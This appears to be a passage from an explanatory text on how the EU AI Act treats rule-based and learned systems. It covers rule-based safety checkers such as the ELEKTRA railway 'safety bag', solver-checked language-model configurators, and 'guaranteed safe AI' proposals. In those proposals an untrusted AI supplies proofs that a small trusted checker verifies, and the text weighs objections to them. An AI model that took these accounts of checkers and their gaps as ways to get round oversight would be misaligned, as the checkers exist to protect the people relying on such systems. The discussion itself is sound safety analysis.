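The European Union's AI Act comes closest to separating systems that follow written rules from other systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as recommendations or decisions. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that "may" makes learning in use optional, so the definition includes models that stop learning before deployment.

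Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage before the articles, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" from the definition of AI systems. But it includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that infer from encoded knowledge. A rule-based expert system fits both descriptions, because people write its rules and an engine draws inferences from them.

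The Commission approved a draft of its guidelines in February 2025 and adopted them that July. The guidelines include expert systems in the definition of an AI system, citing early medical diagnosis programs as a prominent example. They exclude software that follows fixed instructions without machine learning or logic-based inference. However, they also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining which ones, so it is unclear which expert systems the definition covers. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

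The table applies the guidelines to the anaemia rules and to some of the Commission's own examples:

| Program | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia rules run by an inference engine | AI system | The engine chains through knowledge that experts encoded |
| The same anaemia rules as spreadsheet formulas | Probably not an AI system | The spreadsheet carries out fixed instructions |
| Chess program that searches moves and scores positions by a written formula | Not an AI system | It uses a classical heuristic |
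| Forecast of tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | Not an AI system | It makes only a basic estimate, although the estimate comes from data |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | AI system | It uses machine learning |

The inference engine and the spreadsheet could give every patient the same advice, so their different legal status would not reflect a difference in harm. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says each system must be assessed separately. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

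### European duties for systems that keep learning

The Act imposes few duties on a system just for being an AI system. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those used in certain sensitive decisions and in some products that need safety approval. R1 would count as an AI system because its engine reasoned from expert knowledge, but configuring computers for sale isn't a high-risk use.

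Two articles of the Act cover high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, as happened when the heater recommender learned from sales it had caused. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, which checks a system against the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exception works much like FDA's change control plans.

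The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, but the high-risk duties have not yet started. Most were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

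### Should simple rules escape these duties?

The exclusion can affect systems that handle public benefits. The Act lists AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A European copy of Robodebt would reclaim benefits, but its method, dividing a year's income by 26, looks like the basic data processing that the Commission excludes. An agency that used a neural network to estimate the same debts would have to meet the high-risk duties.

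There are good reasons to exclude some rule-based systems from the Act. Otherwise it would cover almost every spreadsheet and payroll program, leaving regulators less time for systems that are hard to understand. A written rule also has authors who can answer for it, and a judge can compare it directly with the law. Other laws still apply to excluded systems. EU data protection law restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are based solely on automated processing, whatever the method. EU medical device law classifies software largely by how much harm a wrong decision based on it could do.

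But the main duties that don't apply to simple rules have little to do with learning. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep logs, give users adequate information and make human oversight possible. Robodebt's designers needed to do all of these things, and the scheme ran for four years even though its formula was simple. The Act also adapts its requirements to systems that developers haven't trained on data, by applying its data-quality rules only to the data used for testing.

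The exclusion can also lead agencies to choose the worse system. Suppose an agency can choose between a formula that miscalculates 30 debts in 100 and a learned model that miscalculates 10. If only the model requires an expensive assessment, the agency has a financial reason to choose the formula, even though it makes three times as many mistakes. A developer could also rewrite an inference engine's rules as ordinary code to avoid the definition. The new program would be no safer, and the rules might be harder to check.

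The law has to exclude some software, which justifies leaving out a sales dashboard but is a weak reason to leave out a formula that decides whether someone owes the state thousands of euros. Lawmakers can instead decide what to cover based on how a system's decisions affect people. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, and names rules-based systems alongside machine learning. Officials complete a questionnaire that places each system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels carry more duties. Departments therefore have to assess even simple programs to find out that few duties apply. The directive doesn't bind private companies.

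## Can a rule base make a learned system safer?

A fixed rule base can check a learned system's output rather than replace the system. One part of the program proposes an action, and the rules accept or reject it. The part that proposes actions can be too complicated for anyone to understand, as long as no action takes effect until the rules accept it. Railway engineers in Austria used this design in the 1980s, well before anyone applied it to machine learning.

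### The railway safety bag

An interlocking is equipment that prevents dangerous train movements, such as two trains entering the same stretch of track. Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking, ELEKTRA, in 1985. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, explain that it has two channels with different designs, which makes the same design fault less likely to affect both. One channel is a conventional program that processes commands step by step. The other, called the safety bag, is a rule-based expert system that checks those commands.

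*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype with roughly 100 to 200 safety conditions written as production rules. The prototype was written in the rule language OPS83, while the version that went into service used PAMELA, a rule language for real-time systems.

In simplified form, with invented details, a command passes through the two channels like this:

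1. A signaller requests a route from platform 2 to the main line.
2. The conventional channel works out that one set of points must move and one signal must turn green.
3. The safety bag compares both commands with the current state of the track. One rule rejects any command to move points while a train is standing on them. Another rejects a green signal if the route crosses one already reserved for another train.
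4. The equipment acts only if the safety bag accepts the commands. Otherwise the signal stays red.

The safety bag doesn't have to find a good route, just as the program that checked an aircraft's balance didn't have to find the best loading plan. Rejecting a route is also safe on a railway, because a train can wait at a red signal.

The first ELEKTRA system started work in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports an installation with 188 sets of points at a marshalling yard in Wels. Thales, a later maker of the system, describes one with 232 sets at Linz central station and lists others in Hungary, Bulgaria and Switzerland. It doesn't mention the safety bag, so the later installations may not all have kept the rule-based channel. Long service shows that railways found the design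 practical, but not that the rules made it safer, because the conventional channel may rarely have made a dangerous mistake for them to stop.

People wrote both of ELEKTRA's channels. The rules examine only the commands, so they could check a neural network's commands in the same way. But a network might produce commands that the people who wrote the rules never imagined a railway program would issue.

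### A learned recommender behind hard constraints

The same design works for recommendations. Suppose the heater shop trains a model on past sales, and the model ranks the four heaters 1, 2, 4, 3 for a customer who wants to heat a bathroom. The rule that a bathroom heater must be splash-proof removes heaters 1 and 2, so the customer sees heater 4 and then heater 3. The model still determines the order of the safe heaters, so the shop still benefits from what the model learned about customers. The constraints in OaSiS checked cancer treatment proposals in a similar way, but those proposals included changes made by doctors.

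Developers can also try to build the rules into the model during training. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Industrial Configuration* (Valerio, Kogler and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender at Siemens that uses earlier customers' choices to predict which product features a customer will want. Training penalizes predictions that break engineering rules. The penalty discourages violations but does not guarantee that the model follows the rules, although the paper describes them as enforced "by construction".

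They are more cautious about training a language model with feedback from a constraint solver. The trained model responds faster because it no longer has to consult the solver, but its compliance with the rules becomes statistical instead of guaranteed. They therefore say safety-critical uses may still need a final check, and they recommend a solver as the outer safety layer. Their experiments are preliminary and they give no error rates, so the argument for that layer is based on how a solver works, not on measured results.

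### What gets past the rules

The benefit of a checker depends on two numbers:

unsafe proposals accepted = share of proposals that are unsafe × share of those that the rules miss

Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 proposals are unsafe and the rules miss 5 per cent of those. The rules stop 950 of the 1,000 unsafe proposals, and the other 50, or 0.05 per cent of all proposals, take effect. The checker has therefore cut the number of unsafe proposals that take effect by a factor of 20.

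The result is much worse if the rules miss the same dangers as the model. For example, a hospital's doctors may not know that a new antibiotic can damage the kidneys, so they write no rule about it and prescribe it freely, and the model learns from their records. The model often proposes the drug, and no rule blocks it. If shared gaps like this make the rules miss half of the unsafe proposals, 500 unsafe proposals out of 100,000 get through, or 0.5 per cent.

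Separate development doesn't remove this danger. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently from one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for all the programmers. A learned model and a hand-written rule base differ more than those programs did, but they can still depend on the same incomplete medical knowledge.

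Improving the model may also help less than expected. If further training eliminates 900 of the 950 unsafe proposals that the rules already stopped, the model's own error rate falls by 90 per cent, but the 50 that the rules miss still reach patients. Testers need to measure the rules' miss rate on unsafe proposals that this model actually makes. Testing on a list of known dangers would make the rules look better than they are, because people tend to write rules for the dangers they know.

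Designers can reduce the problem of unnamed hazards by writing rules that accept only drug combinations with evidence of safety, instead of rules that reject only those known to be dangerous. A new antibiotic would then fail the check until someone had studied it. The stricter rules would also produce more false rejections. If they rejected 2 per cent of the 99,000 safe proposals, 1,980 patients would need a specialist's decision, and the delay might harm some of them.

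### Language models in front of configurators

A checker can also fail because it receives the wrong description of the case. This matters because language models are increasingly used to translate customers' requests from ordinary words into formal requirements, and a solver then finds a product that meets them. Kovács (2026) describes a similar approach for engineers who configure manufacturing systems.

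Kogler, Chen and colleagues, in *Configuration Copilot*, built such a system at Siemens in 2024. One of their examples is a request for a metro wagon that holds more than 120 people, has room for 40 to sit and has red seats. A language model turned it into three requirements:

- passengers > 120
- seats = 40
- colour of every seat = red

The solver combined these with the rules for wagons. One rule allows four seats per metre of length and counts three standing passengers as one seat. For 160 passengers, the solver chose a 20-metre wagon with 40 seats and 120 standing places. This exactly reaches the 80-seat limit for 20 metres, because 40 + 120/3 = 80.

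A second language model then gave the customer a misleading description of the correct configuration. It wrote that the wagon had space for 160 passengers and standing room for "an additional 120 people", which sounds like 280 in total. Kogler and colleagues did not formally evaluate this step.

Kogler and colleagues did test the translation into requirements, on 30 requests for wagons and 30 for mobile phones. The best of four models scored 0.78 for wagons and 0.79 for phones, where 1 is a perfect match with the expected requirements. The score includes partial credit, so it is not the share of requests translated correctly. The models were small and performed worse on more complex cases, and the researchers suggest larger models as one remedy.

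Longer requests also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a request has 20 parameters and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one request in five will contain a mistake.

Language models can translate more accurately when the task is narrow. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) reports perfect test accuracy when language models turned written requirements for pieces of text into Python programs that check the text. Such requirements state exactly what to check, so the model doesn't have to guess, as it often does with a customer's request.

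### Valid products that nobody asked for

Valerio and colleagues list four ways a language model fails when it configures products alone. It invents features, gives real features illegal values, combines features that can't go together, or produces a valid product that doesn't meet the customer's needs. A solver can prevent the first three but not the fourth, because its only information about those needs comes from the translation.

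An experiment with software requirements shows both the benefit of adding rules to a learned system and the gap that remains. In *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring*, Ibrahim (2026) gave a small language model 37 project descriptions, such as one for a small business that needed to keep records of its email. The model selected requirements from a catalogue, and a fixed program checked the selection against rules such as "choose exactly one database". When a selection broke a rule, the program sent the model an error message and the model tried again.

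In 19 of the 37 projects (51 per cent), the checker rejected at least one selection, so the final requirements would have broken a rule without it. Ibrahim inferred this from the logs and did not rerun the projects without the checker. With the checker, two projects (5 per cent) still ended with violations because the model didn't correct them within the permitted number of attempts, and the program released those requirements anyway. In a safety-critical system, a failed check should block the output.

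A more powerful model had no violations in any of the 37 projects, but only 72 per cent of the requirements it selected counted as correct, compared with 94 per cent for the small model. Those percentages are rough, because Ibrahim had hand-made answers for only three projects and mostly judged the others by whether the requirements shared keywords with the description. They still show that a system can follow every rule and match the request poorly.

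Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, from Ericsson and two other Swedish and Italian institutions, prevent invalid choices instead of rejecting them afterwards. Before the language model chooses each part of a product, a solver works out which values could still lead to a valid result, and the model can choose only from those. Their example is a laptop with these rules:

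- A dedicated graphics processor requires an extended battery.
- An i7 or i9 processor requires at least 16 GB of memory.
- At least 16 GB of memory requires an extended battery.

If the model chooses an i7, the solver removes the 8 GB option. Whichever memory size the model then picks, only the extended battery remains. The laptop is certain to be valid, but a customer who asked for a standard battery won't get one, although an i5 with 8 GB would have allowed it.

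Their second method tries to avoid this. Before each choice, the model judges whether any of the remaining values suits the request. If none does, the program rules those values out and goes back to change an earlier choice. Previti and colleagues compared the methods on 98 requests that they had selected because such conflicts arose. The first method gave an unsuitable product in 92 cases and the second in 13, according to the same language model that had made the choices. A different model counted 90 and 14. Because of how the requests were selected, these aren't typical error rates, but they show how often a valid result can be the wrong one when the request and the rules conflict.

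They also tested 35 requests that no valid product could meet. The first method returned a product every time. In 33 cases, the second correctly reported that there was no solution, and in the other two it returned a product that contradicted the request.

An error that leads to the wrong battery is a nuisance, but the same kind of error can disable a safety rule. If a customer wants a heater for "the room where I dry off after swimming" and the model records the room as a bedroom, the rule about bathrooms never applies. The solver then recommends heater 1 and can prove that it satisfies every constraint.

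Designers can make this less likely by asking directly about the few facts that trigger safety rules, with a menu instead of a free-text box. They can also show the customer the recorded facts before the solver runs. The display should come straight from the formal requirements, because a second language model could describe them wrongly, as it did with the wagon. If the room is unknown, the program can treat it as a bathroom, which costs some customers a little more.

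### When the facts come from sensors

Railways have the same problem even without a language model. If both of ELEKTRA's channels relied on a detector that reported an occupied track as empty, both would approve a green signal, and every rule would have worked as written. Engineers have long designed track detectors to fail in the safer direction. A common type passes a current through the rails, and a train's wheels divert it before it reaches the receiver. A broken wire or a power cut also stops the current, so the detector reports the track as occupied even if it is empty, and trains wait.

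A neural network that identifies objects in camera images has no such built-in direction of failure. If the network misses a pedestrian, the rule "brake if a pedestrian is in the road" doesn't fire. More rules won't help if they all depend on the same network for their facts. The checker needs another source of information, such as a radar that measures the distance to any solid object without identifying it. With a rule to brake for anything close ahead, the car would stop for the pedestrian, but sometimes also for a plastic bag.

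This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to surround learned components with simpler systems. It also means that a rule base can help most where the dangerous conditions can be stated in a few terms and measured without the learned system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same idea to AI systems that can do far more than recommend products. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AI that provably meets requirements set by people. Their argument relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. An untrusted AI could write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and a small checking program that people understand could confirm each step. They also hope AI will help turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code, which is easier to reason about. They argue that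 no other path can guarantee safe and controllable AI at a human level or beyond.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

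On a railway, the world model might describe the tracks, the trains and their braking distances, and the specification might require that no two trains ever collide. The verifier would have to prove that a proposed set of commands keeps the trains apart. This goes further than the safety bag, whose rules list commands to reject, because a verifier computes the consequences of each command and could reject one that no rule lists. The proof can also be probabilistic, showing for example that the chance of a collision is below one in a billion.

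The main objection is that nobody can verify the world model itself. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof establishes facts about a model, and that the best available guarantees about the physical world will cover rough approximations over short periods. Living things and societies are too complicated to describe precisely, and nobody can measure their current state in enough detail to predict what they will do next.

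Suppose a proof puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million if the world model is right, and reviewers are 99 per cent confident that it is. The proof doesn't limit the risk if the model is wrong, so the reviewers can't put the overall chance of disaster below about 1 per cent. Better evidence for the model would lower that figure far more than a stricter proof would.

Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for models that include their own uncertainty. If a train needs between 600 and 1,100 metres to stop, depending on the weather, the model can cover every distance up to 1,500 metres. A proof based on that range doesn't require anyone to predict the weather. Supporters also suggest starting with engineered systems that people already model well, such as electricity grids. The operator can compare the model's predictions with events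 and hand control to a simple backup when the two diverge. This works only if the divergence shows before the harm is done.

Another reply is that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that critics can examine and test them. This is a fair point against relying on tests alone, since testers also assume that future cases will resemble past ones, but the explicit assumptions may still be false.

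These replies are convincing for trains but much less so for an AI that advises people or acts across the internet. A conservative model has to cover everything that might plausibly happen. For a train, that is a range of braking distances, but for a person reading advice, it includes misunderstanding the advice, ignoring it or passing it on to someone it would harm. A verifier that accounted for all of these could approve almost nothing. Modellers could narrow the range by assuming that people usually respond sensibly, but the proof would then depend on an assumption that nobody knows how to verify.
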